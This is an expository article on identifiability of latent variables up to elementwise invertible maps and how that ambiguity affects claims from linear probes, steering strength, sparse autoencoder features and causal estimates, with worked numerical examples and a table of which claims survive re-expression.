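# Linear probes, steering strength and feature arithmetic when latents are identified only up to elementwise maps

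## What it means to identify latents up to elementwise invertible maps

A latent-variable model explains data in terms of unmeasured quantities, called latents. For example, photographs of plates vary with the plates' size, brightness and tilt, and emails vary with their writers' formality and mood. The model assumes that some fixed function f turns the latents z = (z_1, …, z_n) into the observed data, x = f(z). To recover the latents, researchers train an encoder, a function that takes x and returns recovered latents ẑ = (ẑ_1, …, ẑ_n), with one learned coordinate for each latent they hope to find.

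Identifiability theory is the part of statistics that studies how much of z could be recovered this way with unlimited data. When f is nonlinear, z can usually be recovered only in part. Many theorems identify each latent only up to its position in the list and an unknown invertible function of its own, so size may be recovered as size, its logarithm or its cube. This matters for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks, because researchers fit straight lines to learned coordinates, add multiples of learned directions, subtract one feature from another and set cutoffs on features. The results of these operations depend on the scale on which a variable is expressed as well as on which variable it is.

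### The model and what the data leave open

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable when no two settings of its parameters give the same distribution of observed data. They use a simulated coin as an example of a model that is not identifiable. A program draws a normal variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ and reports heads when the draw is at least zero. The chance of heads depends only on μ/σ, so μ = 1 and σ = 2 give the same coin as μ = 2 and σ = 4 (heads about 69% of the time). Even unlimited tosses would therefore identify the pair (μ, σ) only up to a common rescaling.

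*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) defines identification of latents using the composite map h(z) = encoder(f(z)), which takes the true latents z to the recovered ones. The encoder identifies the latents up to a family G of transformations when h belongs to G. We cannot compute h directly because we do not observe z. An identification theorem states that h belongs to G for every encoder that fits the data and meets the theorem's conditions.

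Let f be any function that turns plate size and the other latents into photographs. A second model can use u = log(size) as its first latent, compute e^u, and then apply f. A third can start from the cube of size and take the cube root before applying f. All three models produce every photograph with the same probability. Such a change, called a re-expression, alters the latents' values but not the fit to the data. Choosing one version over another would require an assumption about f or about how sizes are distributed.

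### Why independence alone is not enough

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the latents are statistically independent. If f is linear, so that x = Az with an invertible matrix A, and at most one latent is Gaussian, the data determine all the latents up to order, sign and scale. Two or more Gaussian latents can't be separated from one another, because a cloud of independent Gaussian variables with equal variance looks the same after any rotation.

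One might expect independence to do similar work for a nonlinear f. It does not, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that without limits on f there are always infinitely many solutions. The underlying construction goes back to Georges Darmois in the early 1950s. Take two observed variables and keep x_1 as it is. Replace x_2 by its percentile among all the data points that share the same x_1:

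g(x_1, x_2) = P(X_2 ≤ x_2 | X_1 = x_1).

Whatever the value of x_1, this percentile is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it is independent of x_1. The pair (x_1, g) is therefore a valid set of independent components. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023), in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Principled Disentanglement in Unsupervised Deep Learning*, call it absurd that whichever variable happened to be measured first always qualifies as a component. Worse, one can mix x_1 and x_2 first and apply the same construction to the result.

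A second construction brings back the rotation problem, even for someone who already has the true latents. It converts size and brightness to percentiles, turns the percentiles into standard normal scores, rotates the pair by 45 degrees and converts back. The new coordinates are independent and have the same distributions as before. A plate at the 84th percentile of size (a score of about 1) and the median of brightness (a score of 0) gets rotated scores of 0.71 and 0.71, which put it at the 76th percentile on both new coordinates. A plate of median size at the 84th percentile of brightness gets −0.71 and 0.71, the 24th and 76th percentiles. The second new coordinate depends on both latents, and it is the same for these two plates even though one is large and the other is bright. Non-Gaussianity solved the rotation problem in the linear case, but it doesn't help here because a nonlinear map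 can give a coordinate any distribution.

### Conditions that bring the latents back

The constructions above rely on data points that are independent draws from a single distribution. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, drop that restriction by adding a second observed variable u. For the plates, let u be the workshop that made each one. Their main theorem has these assumptions:

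- Each latent's distribution varies with the workshop, but within any one workshop the latents are independent of each other.
- The densities are smooth. Both f and the encoder are smooth and invertible, with smooth inverses.
- There are at least 2n + 1 workshops, and they change the distributions of the n latents in sufficiently different ways.
- Training fits a flexible classifier that separates true pairs (x, u) from pairs in which someone has shuffled the workshop labels. The classifier scores a pair by a sum of terms, each of which uses u and one output of the encoder. The data are unlimited.

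Under the theorem, each of the n outputs is an invertible function of exactly one latent. With three latents, the theorem requires seven workshops.

Let q_i(z_i, u) be the log density of latent i in workshop u. At any given point, the first and second derivatives of all the q_i with respect to their latents form a vector of 2n numbers for each workshop. The workshops are "sufficiently different" if subtracting one reference workshop's vector from those of the other 2n workshops gives 2n linearly independent vectors.

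That condition is what forces the latents apart. Express each true latent as a function v_i of the recovered ones. The form of the classifier makes the workshop-dependent part of the log density a sum of terms in one recovered coordinate each, so its mixed derivative with respect to two different coordinates ẑ_j and ẑ_k is zero. Comparing any workshop with the reference one, and writing Δ for the difference, the chain rule gives

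Σ_i [ Δq_i″ · (∂v_i/∂ẑ_j)(∂v_i/∂ẑ_k) + Δq_i′ · ∂²v_i/∂ẑ_j∂ẑ_k ] = 0.

The term for how f stretches space does not depend on the workshop, so it has dropped out. This leaves 2n equations in 2n unknowns: the n products of derivatives and the n mixed second derivatives. Because the equations are linearly independent, every unknown must be zero. Since the products are zero, no true latent varies with two recovered coordinates at once. The argument does not constrain how v_i bends along its one coordinate, so the theorem identifies the latents only up to an elementwise map.

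The independence condition fails when the workshops differ only in the average of each latent and every latent is Gaussian with a fixed variance. The second derivative of a Gaussian log density is −1/σ², which is then the same in every workshop, so half the entries of every difference vector are zero and the 2n vectors cannot be independent. In such cases, an unknown linear mixing of the recovered coordinates can remain.

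Time can replace the workshop label. In a video, the components are independent of each other at every time lag as well as at the same instant, which gives many more constraints than unrelated frames would. In their review of identifiability theory, Hyvärinen and colleagues report that components with rich enough temporal dependence can be recovered up to monotone functions. If a method relies on variances that change between segments, however, the simplest models recover only the square of each component. Squaring a tilt that runs from −30 to 30 degrees merges left with right, so this is less than elementwise identification. Newer work on time series still tends to reach only elementwise identification. For example, *Meta-iLaD* (2026), which learns latent dynamics across several environments, proves recovery up to a permutation and an invertible component-wise transformation.

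An assumption about f can replace the auxiliary variable. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (Zheng, Ng and Zhang, 2022) assumes that for every latent there is a set of observed variables whose only shared influence is that latent. For example, suppose one sensor responds to size and tilt, a second to size and brightness, and a third to brightness and tilt. The first and second share only size, the second and third only brightness, and the first and third only tilt. The estimation method selects the sparsest pattern of influences that fits the data, because a solution that mixed the latents would need a denser one. If the latents are independent, f is smooth and invertible, and its derivatives vary enough, the latents are again identified up to their order and an elementwise map.

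In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) proved a similar theorem for a widely used kind of generative model and wrote that the leftover map "may be inconsequential in many applications". That is fair for separating mixed signals or sorting plates from small to large. It is much less obvious when the goal is to add 2 to a recovered coordinate and say what happened to the plate.

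### Three families of ambiguity

Three families of transformations cover most of the results in this area.

| Family | Form | Example, starting from (size, brightness) |
|---|---|---|
| Elementwise | ẑ_i = h_i(z_π(i)), each h_i invertible | (log size, brightness³) |
| Affine (linear if b = 0) | ẑ = Az + b, with A an invertible matrix | (size + brightness, size − brightness) |
| Scale | ẑ_i = a_i·z_π(i) + b_i, with a_i ≠ 0 | (3·brightness, 1 − 2·size) |

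Here π is an unknown permutation. In the first family, each recovered coordinate depends on only one latent, but the unknown functions h_i can stretch some parts of that latent's range and squeeze others. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit whose temperature, resistance, current and voltage are recovered as tanh T, R³, the cube root of I and sinh V. In the second family, there is no nonlinear distortion, but each coordinate may mix all the latents.

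Elementwise and affine identification can't be ranked by strength, because neither class of maps contains the other. An affine map takes equal steps to equal steps. Sizes 1, 2 and 3 have logarithms 0, 0.69 and 1.10, so the steps are 0.69 and 0.41, and the map from (size, brightness) to (log size, brightness) is elementwise but not affine. The map from (size, brightness) to (size + brightness, brightness) is affine but not elementwise. Its first coordinate is 5 both for a plate of size 1 and brightness 4 and for a plate of size 4 and brightness 1, so it is not an invertible function of either latent alone. On a plot, an elementwise map keeps the grid lines parallel to the axes but can space them unevenly, and it generally turns a diagonal line into a curve. An affine map keeps every straight line straight but can change the directions of the axes.

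The overlap between the elementwise and affine families is small. If an affine map h(z) = Az + b is also elementwise, each output depends on exactly one latent, so each row of A has exactly one nonzero entry. Since A is invertible, those entries fall in different columns. The map can therefore only reorder the latents, multiply each by a nonzero factor and add a shift, which is the scale family. So a representation that satisfied both an elementwise theorem and an affine one would be fixed up to order, scale and shift. Some theorems reach this result directly under stronger assumptions. For example, *Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) obtains an affine map that reduces to the scale family when the latents are independent within each component of a Gaussian mixture. Other theorems allow more maps than either family alone. The general form of the theorem by Khemakhem and colleagues allows each latent to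 be transformed nonlinearly and the results to be mixed by a matrix, which reduces to a reordering only under further conditions.

### What continuity adds

Every continuous invertible function on an interval either preserves order or reverses it, though a discontinuous one may do neither. Suppose h is continuous and invertible, and that for some sizes a < b < c the value h(b) lies above both h(a) and h(c). By continuity, h takes any value between h(b) and the larger of the other two at least once between a and b and again between b and c. Two different sizes would then share one value, which contradicts invertibility. The same argument rules out h(b) lying below both, so h always increases or always decreases.

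Size, its logarithm and its cube therefore rank the plates in the same order, while 1/size reverses it. Each latent's order can reverse independently of the others. In most of the elementwise theorems, the maps are continuous. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines the ambiguity by functions that are smooth and have smooth inverses, which is slightly stricter than continuity. This condition allows the cube for sizes, which are positive, but not for a latent that passes through zero, where the cube root has infinite slope.

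An invertible function that is not continuous may not preserve order. Suppose sizes run from 1 up to but not including 3, and a function adds 1 to every size below 2 and subtracts 1 from the rest. This function is invertible and involves only one latent, yet it maps sizes 1.9 and 2.0 to 2.9 and 1.0. An arbitrary invertible function is guaranteed to preserve only whether two plates have the same size. Even a smooth function can fail to preserve order if the range has a gap. If plates come in sizes 1 to 2 and 3 to 4, h can be increasing on the small plates and decreasing on the large ones. For a latent with a few separate values, such as the language of a document, continuity does not constrain order at all.

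### Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers mostly work with activations, the list of numbers that a layer of a neural network computes for a given input. To fit activations into the model above, one can either treat the network as the encoder and its activations as ẑ, or treat the activations as the data x and train a further map to extract latents from them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) recommends the second approach.

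A linear probe predicts a property from a layer's activations a, using a weighted sum w·a + c. The property might be the size of an object in a picture, or whether a chatbot is about to refuse a request. When the probe is accurate, the property is decodable from that layer. Joshi and colleagues stress that this shows an association, and does not on its own establish that changing the activations along w would change the network's behaviour.

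Researchers steer a network by replacing its activations a with a + αv while it runs, for example to make the output more formal or less evasive. The direction v is called the steering vector, and the multiplier α is the steering strength. They often compute v as the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of inputs. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the choice of v as a latent-variable identification problem of the kind described above.

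A sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents activations as a combination of a few features from a very large learned set. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) uses a version in which an encoder computes a code s = ReLU(W_e·a + b_e), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and a decoder reconstructs the activations as â = W_d·s + b_d. Training minimises ‖â − a‖² plus a penalty proportional to the number of nonzero entries in s. The decoder gives each feature a direction, and the feature's entry in s is its strength on a given input. Because the decoder is linear by design, the features combine additively even if the latents behind the activations do not.

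All of these practices rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues with popularising the term, but people use it to mean different things. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) contrasts a reading in which features are one-dimensional directions with a more demanding one, in which the representations of two features add and scaling a feature scales its representation. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes both directions and addition from mere linear separability, which it notes has wide support in modern models but does not guarantee directions that can be used for manipulation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis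 as a family of claims that differ in which representations they count as the same. On that view, a statement of the hypothesis must specify a family of transformations, much as an identification theorem must specify its G.

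## How to test whether a claim survives re-expression

An identification theorem leaves open a family G of re-expressions that fit the data equally well. It therefore supports a claim about the latents only if the claim holds in every one of those versions. Checking this takes three steps:

1. Write the claim as a sentence that is either true or false. Name the object it is about, such as a number, a ranking or a direction, and state how to compute that object from the recovered latents.
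2. Apply a re-expression from G to the latents and compute the object again by the same method, refitting any probe or direction that depends on them.
3. See whether the truth value of the sentence has changed.

If even one re-expression in G changes a claim's truth value, the data and assumptions do not determine whether the claim is true. Showing that a claim survives requires an argument that covers every re-expression in G.

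Three plates have sizes 1, 2 and 4, and the claim to test is that the second gap in size is larger than the first. On the original scale the gaps are 1 and 2, so the claim is true. On the log scale the values are 0, 0.69 and 1.39, so the gaps are equal and the claim is false. Elementwise identification permits both scales, so it cannot support the claim. It can support the claim that the middle plate lies between the other two, which is true on every continuous invertible scale. The claim that the third plate has the highest value is true on every increasing scale but false on a decreasing one such as 1/size. Knowing which plate is larger in a single pair rules out the decreasing scales, and the claim then holds.

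The refitting in step 2 matters because a linear probe with its old weights w will usually predict badly after an affine re-expression replaces ẑ by Aẑ. The refitted weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw give exactly the old predictions, so a claim about the probe's accuracy survives even though the weights have changed.

The test requires knowing G. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022) proved in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* that a re-expression belongs to G exactly when the model's set of functions f and its set of latent distributions both permit it. For example, if f is linear and the model fixes the latents as independent standard Gaussians, linearity permits every invertible matrix, but the fixed distribution permits only rotations and reflections among them. Linear ICA does not fix the latents' variances, so rescaling stays in G.

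Xi and Bloem-Reddy describe the test as comparing two laboratories that fit different but equivalent models to the same data. A task passes if both laboratories always get the same output. Adding a fixed amount δ to one recovered coordinate and decoding the result fails for most models. The laboratories agree for every δ, coordinate and data point only if their latents differ by a constant shift. Tests of statistical independence pass under elementwise identification, since applying an invertible function to each of two variables doesn't change whether they are independent.

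### Specifying a claim by group, object, procedure and predicate

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* turns the test into a specification with four parts:

- a group G of transformations that count as changes of description;
- a space M of possible objects, with a rule for how each g in G changes an object;
- a procedure F that computes the object from a representation φ;
- a predicate P, the property that the claim asserts of the object.

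The procedure must satisfy F(g·φ) = g·F(φ), so that transforming the representation transforms the object by the stated rule. The predicate must satisfy P(g·m) = P(m). Together these give P(F(g·φ)) = P(F(φ)), so the claim keeps its truth value.

For example, let F compute a steering vector v as the difference in average activations between two sets of inputs. Under an affine map a → Aa + t, the shift t cancels and v becomes Av, so the claim that v is parallel to a second such vector u survives every affine map. The claim that v and u are at right angles survives only rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform rescaling. The claim that v has length 3 survives rotations, reflections and shifts, but not rescaling. All three claims use the same procedure but survive under different groups. The paper measures a claim's strength by the largest group under which it survives, because any claim survives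 under a small enough group.

The groups in that paper are all affine or smaller, but its two conditions also make sense for elementwise maps. For these maps, the problem starts with F, because no rule can compute the new difference in averages from v alone, whatever P is. The average of the log sizes is not the log of the average size, so the new difference also depends on how the sizes are spread out within each set of inputs.

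Researchers can't always choose G freely, because a network's architecture may already realise some re-expressions. Ordinary attention compares a query vector q with a key vector k by computing q·k. Doubling the first coordinate of every query and halving the first coordinate of every key leaves these products, and therefore the network's output, unchanged. But the cosine similarity between the keys (1, 0) and (1, 1) falls from 0.71 to 0.45. The paper applies this point to KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. Two networks that compute the same function could therefore discard different tokens. A claim about the function must survive at least the re-expressions that the architecture realises.

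### Causal validity

Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, apply the same idea to causal questions. They treat the recovered latents Ẑ as measurements of the true latents Z. They call a measurement causally valid for an estimand g (the quantity a study aims to compute) when g(Z) = g(Ẑ).

Average treatment effects on latents fail this condition. Suppose brightness equals 3 times size plus independent noise, so each extra unit of size adds 3 units of brightness on average. If the recovered latents are 2·size and −brightness, the estimated effect is −1.5. Scaling the cause by α₁ and the effect by α₂ multiplies the answer by α₂/α₁, so identification up to scale is too weak, and elementwise identification is weaker still. If the recovered cause is u = log(size), the effect of a small step in u is 3 times the plate's size per unit of u, so it differs between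 plates of different sizes.

Mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, does survive, since an invertible function of a variable carries the same information as the variable itself. So does adjustment for a latent confounder, a variable that influences both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose potters fire large plates hotter, and large plates also crack more often. To find the effect of heat, one compares hot and cool firings among plates of equal size and then averages over sizes:

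E[Y | do(T = t)] = E_W[ E(Y | W, T = t) ],

where T is the heat, Y is cracking, W is size, and do(T = t) means that someone sets the heat to t. Plates with equal sizes have equal log sizes, so the comparison groups and their weights are the same on either scale. Several confounders can even be mixed together, provided the mixing is invertible.

This guarantee covers the estimand, but a particular estimator may still fail. Yao and colleagues adjust by linear regression in their simulation and describe that as invariant too, but it is not invariant in general. Let W be standard normal, let T be W plus independent noise of variance 1, and let Y equal W, so that T has no effect on Y. Regressing Y on T and W gives T a coefficient of 0. Replacing W with W + W³ in the regression changes that coefficient to 0.21, even with unlimited data, because a linear function of W + W³ cannot remove all of W's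 influence. A regression flexible enough to learn the curve would return 0.

An instrument I is a variable that affects the treatment T but has no other link to the outcome Y. If Y depends linearly on T with slope β, then β = Cov(Y, I)/Cov(T, I). Replacing I with an invertible function of I changes both covariances by the same factor, so the ratio is still β as long as the new denominator is not zero. The paper also proposes the T-MEX score for checking whether each recovered coordinate depends only on the latents it should.

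### Scale types and a table of invariants

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before machine learning researchers did. A committee of the British Association had debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in the transformations that leave a scale's purpose intact. A nominal scale, the weakest type, uses numbers only as labels and permits any one-to-one substitution. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, permits any increasing function. An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, permits only x′ = ax + b with a > 0, and a ratio scale, such as length, permits only x′ = ax. A statistic is appropriate for a scale if it is invariant under that scale's transformations, so medians are appropriate for ordinal scales,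 but means require an interval scale.

Suppes (1959), in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, extended the criterion from statistics to whole sentences. "The mass of the sun is greater than 10⁶" has no definite truth value until someone chooses a unit, while "the sun has at least ten times the mass of the earth" is true in all units. In his second example, test scores only rank people by ability, and a psychologist proposes that whoever has the higher ratio of score to age also has the higher IQ. Suppose a child of 7 scores 3, a child of 12 scores 7, and the younger child has the higher IQ. The ratios are 0.43 and 0.58, so the hypothesis fails for this pair. An increasing map preserves the ranking, but one that changes 3 to 6 and leaves 7 alone raises the first ratio to 0.86, and the pair no longer contradicts the hypothesis.

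When latents are identified up to continuous elementwise maps on an interval, each latent has an ordinal scale of unknown direction. When they are identified up to scale, each has an interval scale, again of unknown direction. The affine family matches none of Stevens's types, because he considered one variable at a time and affine maps can mix several.

The table below applies the test to common claims, assuming that we already know which latent each recovered coordinate represents, that the elementwise maps are continuous, and that each latent ranges over an interval. "Up to reversal" means that the claim survives if we also know which end of the coordinate corresponds to high values of the latent.

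| Quantity | Example of a claim | Elementwise | Affine | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | A is larger than B | Up to reversal | No | Up to reversal |
| Quantiles | A is at the 84th percentile of size | Up to reversal | No | Up to reversal |
| Mutual information | Size gives 0.3 bits about brightness | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pearson correlation | Size and brightness correlate at 0.6 | No | No | Up to sign |
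| Means | Group A has a larger average size than group B | No | No | Up to reversal |
| Differences in one latent | A and B differ in size as much as C and D do | No | No | Yes |
| Differences in all latents | Going from A to B changes the latent vector exactly as going from C to D does | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ratios | A is twice as large as B | No | No | Only without a shift |
| Zero | A has a tilt of zero | No | No | Only without a shift |

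Elementwise maps can reverse the order of two group means. Plates of sizes 1 and 9 have a larger average size than two plates of size 4 (5 versus 4), but a smaller average log size (1.10 versus 1.39). Pearson correlation can also change. A standard normal variable z has a correlation of 1 with itself but only 0.85 with z + z³. Ratios can change even under the scale family, because it includes a shift. A day at 20 °C is not twice as warm as one at 10 °C, since the same temperatures are 68 °F and 50 °F.

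Most of the affine column is "No" because each recovered coordinate may mix several latents. Claims about the whole latent vector can survive, as the row on differences in all latents shows. The right guarantee therefore depends on the task. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) propose affine identification as the minimum for binary classification and elementwise identification as the minimum for editing a network's knowledge, and they rank elementwise identification as the strongest kind. That ranking holds only if the elementwise maps just rescale the latents, because nonlinear maps may turn a straight boundary between two classes into a curved one.

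One can also choose a different quantity that survives re-expression. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, measure the distance between two latent points through the decoder, the function that turns latents into data. They decode the paths between the points and take the length of the shortest one in data space. For plates, this adds up how much the photograph changes as one plate gradually turns into the other. Re-expressing size changes the labels along the path but not the photographs, so the distance stays the same under every smooth re-expression. The proof requires an invertible decoder with no flat spots, and the distance depends on how one measures differences between photographs. It also measures change in the photograph rather than change in size, and a small change in size could alter the photograph a great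 deal.

A sentence that fails the test can still be meaningful. Dzhafarov, in *Empirical Meaningfulness, Measurement-Dependent Constants, and Dimensional Analysis*, points out that if an unambiguous statement fails, one can always reword it to pass by naming the constants that depend on the choice of measurement. "The sun's mass is greater than 10⁶" becomes acceptable once one adds "kilograms". Similarly, "A and B differ by 2" can be reworded as "A and B differ by 2 on the coordinate that this encoder learned", which is true but describes only that encoder.

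### The two-value exception

Claims about binary latents, such as whether a plate has a handle, escape the problem of bending. Suppose a latent takes only the values p and q, and let h be any invertible function of it. Define

a = (h(q) − h(p))/(q − p) and b = h(p) − a·p.

If a latent takes only two values, p and q, any invertible map h agrees at both with an affine function a·x + b, where a = (h(q) − h(p))/(q − p) and b = h(p) − a·p. The slope a is not zero because h is invertible, so h(p) and h(q) differ. If plates come only in sizes 1 and 4, the logarithm gives 0 and 1.39, and so does 0.462·size − 0.462. For a binary latent, allowing any invertible elementwise map therefore adds no ambiguity beyond an unknown scale and shift. The size and sign of the step from "absent" to "present" and the location of zero remain unknown.

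For the same reason, experiments on binary concepts cannot show whether a representation bends its latents. Suppose a researcher checks whether adding a handle changes the recovered vector by the same amount for glazed and unglazed plates. If the latents are identified up to elementwise maps, this check succeeds for every choice of h, because the handle coordinate has only two values and does not depend on the glaze. Detecting a bend requires at least three levels of one latent, such as the sizes 1, 2 and 4 above.

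The relevant number is how many values the latent takes, which may exceed the number of labels. For example, a researcher may label emails as formal or informal even though formality varies continuously. Comparing the most formal emails with the most informal ones will not show whether the map is nonlinear, but a nonlinear map can still affect claims about the emails in between.

The argument above assumes that a binary latent is identified up to an invertible function. Showing that a given method achieves this requires a theorem for discrete latents. Many elementwise theorems instead assume continuous latents, often with smooth densities, and the results of Syrota and colleagues and the measurement maps of Yao and colleagues are for real-valued latents.

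Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration*, work with a binary latent of this kind, A, which equals 1 when a county misreports its disaster losses. Misreporting shifts the reported figure by an amount α. The learned score for A has an arbitrary scale and direction, so they never interpret its values. They estimate α, in the units of the reports, by comparing the reported losses of high-scoring counties with those of similar low-scoring ones. Reversing the score would reverse the sign of this estimate, so in their simulated experiments they fix the direction by assuming α ≥ 0.

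However, they find similar counties by taking nearest neighbours on other recovered latents, which are continuous, and elementwise maps can change which neighbour is nearest. For example, a plate of size 2 is closer to one of size 1 than to one of size 3.5, but on the log scale it is closer to the one of size 3.5. With enough data, every county has near-identical neighbours, so the choice of scale stops mattering.

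### Claims about behaviour and claims about latents

Claims about how steering changes a network's behaviour survive re-expression, because the network's activations are not hidden. Anyone with the weights can read them, add a vector and observe the output. "Adding 4v raises the formality that readers assign to the emails" refers to prompts, activations, a known vector and ratings, and re-expressing a latent changes none of these. The claim also doesn't require v to be unique. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* treats two vectors as equivalent if they give the same outputs for all prompts and strengths. To a linear approximation, adding to v any vector that doesn't affect the later layers' output gives an equivalent vector.

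The objection fails for claims about how far a latent moved. Suppose an encoder gives formality a value of 1 without steering, 2 after adding 2v and 3 after adding 4v. Doubling the strength then moves formality twice as far. For the same activations and outputs, an equally good encoder might give the exponentials of these values, which are 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. On that scale, doubling the strength moves formality almost four times as far.

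Joshi and colleagues note that a steering experiment can establish that the output distribution varies with the strength α, but not that v is the variable the network uses for the concept. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they found that about half were worded in a way that could be read as claiming more than the method supports. They judged the wording by common verbs such as "encodes", so the figure measures how often a stronger reading is possible, not how often researchers intended one.

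A more general form of the objection is that training produces one particular network, and its geometry is a fact regardless of what other versions might exist. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* accepts this for that network. To attribute the geometry to anything more general, we need evidence that it is stable across random seeds and training runs.

Statisticians have had much the same argument about Stevens's scales. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, criticised the use of his scale types to guide the design of statistical software. Stevens himself granted that means of ordinal data often lead to fruitful results. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, traced much of the dispute to two different aims of measurement. One is to represent relations among the things measured, in which case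 the permitted transformations limit what one can conclude. The other is only to predict, and a prediction can succeed on any scale. A steering vector that reliably makes emails more formal meets only the second aim.

Even behavioural claims can depend on the scale of the outcome they measure. If readers rate formality from 1 to 7, averaging the ratings treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 6 to 7, which the readers may not have intended. The share of emails that readers rate above 4 avoids this assumption, because it stays the same under any increasing relabelling of the ratings, as long as the cutoff is relabelled to match.

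## Linear probes and other linear readouts

Suppose that the property a linear probe has to predict really is a weighted sum of the true latents:

y = Σ_i w_i z_i + c.

With elementwise identification we have ẑ_i = h_i(z_i) in place of z_i, once we have renumbered the coordinates to match the latents. Substituting z_i = h_i⁻¹(ẑ_i) gives

y = Σ_i w_i h_i⁻¹(ẑ_i) + c.

The property is still a sum of terms that each depend on one coordinate, and anyone who knew the functions h_i could compute it exactly. But it is linear in the recovered latents only if h_i is affine for every latent with a nonzero weight. A linear probe can therefore fail even though the encoder has lost no information.

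How much accuracy a linear probe loses depends on how nonlinear the elementwise map is. Let y = z_1 + z_2, where the two latents are independent standard normals. If the encoder returns z_1 unchanged but turns z_2 into z_2 + z_2³, the best linear probe has weights 1 and 0.18 and an R² of 0.86. If the encoder turns z_2 into e^(3z_2) instead, the second coordinate is almost useless to a linear probe, and R² drops to 0.50. Taking the logarithm of that coordinate before fitting the probe would bring R² back to 1.

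### Boundaries over several latents

A linear classifier accepts a case when a weighted sum exceeds a cutoff. Suppose a shop scores plates from 0 to 3 on size and on brightness, and accepts a plate when the two scores add up to more than 3.5. It rejects plates at (0, 3) and (3, 0), which both sum to 3, and accepts one at (2, 2), which sums to 4. A straight line separates the accepted plate from the other two.

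An increasing map can send 0 to 0, 2 to 1 and 3 to 2. A smooth curve can pass through these values, so an elementwise theorem permits such a map. Applying it to both scores moves the rejected plates to (0, 2) and (2, 0) and the accepted plate to (1, 1), halfway between them. Any weighted sum at a midpoint is the average of its values at the two ends, so it cannot exceed both, and no line now separates the accepted plate from the rejected ones. The shop's rule still works, but its boundary in the new coordinates is a curve.

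Conversely, if the second version were the true one, the inverse map would make an inseparable set separable. So under elementwise identification, whether a class is linearly separable in the latents depends on which version of them is used, except in cases such as latents that take only two values each.

### Which claims about readouts survive

A cutoff on a single latent is still a cutoff after the elementwise map h. "Size is above 2" becomes "ẑ is above h(2)", or "ẑ is below h(2)" if h reverses order. The same is true of rules that combine such cutoffs, like "size above 2 and brightness below 1". Decision trees that split on one variable at a time learn rules of this kind.

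Measures of ranking also remain valid for a single latent. The most common is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves that AUROC stays the same under any strictly increasing map, because it depends only on which score in each pair is higher. A decreasing map turns it into 1 minus its old value. But AUROC can change when a probe adds several latents together and each is mapped separately. In the shop example, the original sum has an AUROC of 1. After the map, every linear probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because the accepted plate either scores higher than one rejected plate and lower than the other, or ties with both.

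Elementwise maps do not preserve probe weights. In the example with z_2 + z_2³, both latents contribute equally to y, yet the fitted weights are 1 and 0.18. Rescaling the coordinates to equal variance, the usual remedy, gives 1 and 0.85, which still makes the second latent look less important.

Elementwise maps don't preserve calibration either. A probe is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the cases to which it assigns a probability of 0.7 are positive. A logistic probe assumes that the log odds are linear in its inputs. If they are linear in size, they are not linear in log size, so a logistic probe refitted to log size will give probabilities that are too high for some plates and too low for others. Ranking measures won't reveal this, and *PredictaBoard* (2025) warns that a miscalibrated classifier can still have a high AUROC. For example, suppose a negative case has a predicted probability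 of 0.1 and a positive one has 0.9. Cubing both predictions preserves their order but raises the mean squared error from 0.01 to 0.037.

Refitting a linear probe compensates for any affine map applied to the latents, and some theorems guarantee that the latents are identified up to such a map. *Complete or Sparse* (2026), for instance, proves this for classifiers with enough capacity.

### What a successful probe shows about scale

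An accurate linear probe shows that some version of the property is linearly readable, but not that the network uses the property's own scale. If a layer has one activation equal to a plate's size and another equal to the logarithm of that size, one linear probe can read size perfectly and another can read log size perfectly, so success on one scale doesn't rule out the other.

Curvature is also harder to detect when the data cover a narrow range. For numbers spread evenly from 100 to 120, a straight line explains more than 99.9% of the variance in their logarithms. For numbers spread evenly from 1 to 1,000, it explains about 77%.

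Research on how language models represent numbers shows how easily a claim of linear encoding can omit the scale. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) trained linear probes on addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits. Despite the title, the probes predicted log₂ of each number, for numerical stability. The predictions correlated strongly with the true logarithms, but at every layer fewer than half of the reconstructed numbers were within 1% of the right value. Nonlinear probes did no better. This is good evidence that the logarithm is close to linearly readable, but it doesn't show whether the number itself is.

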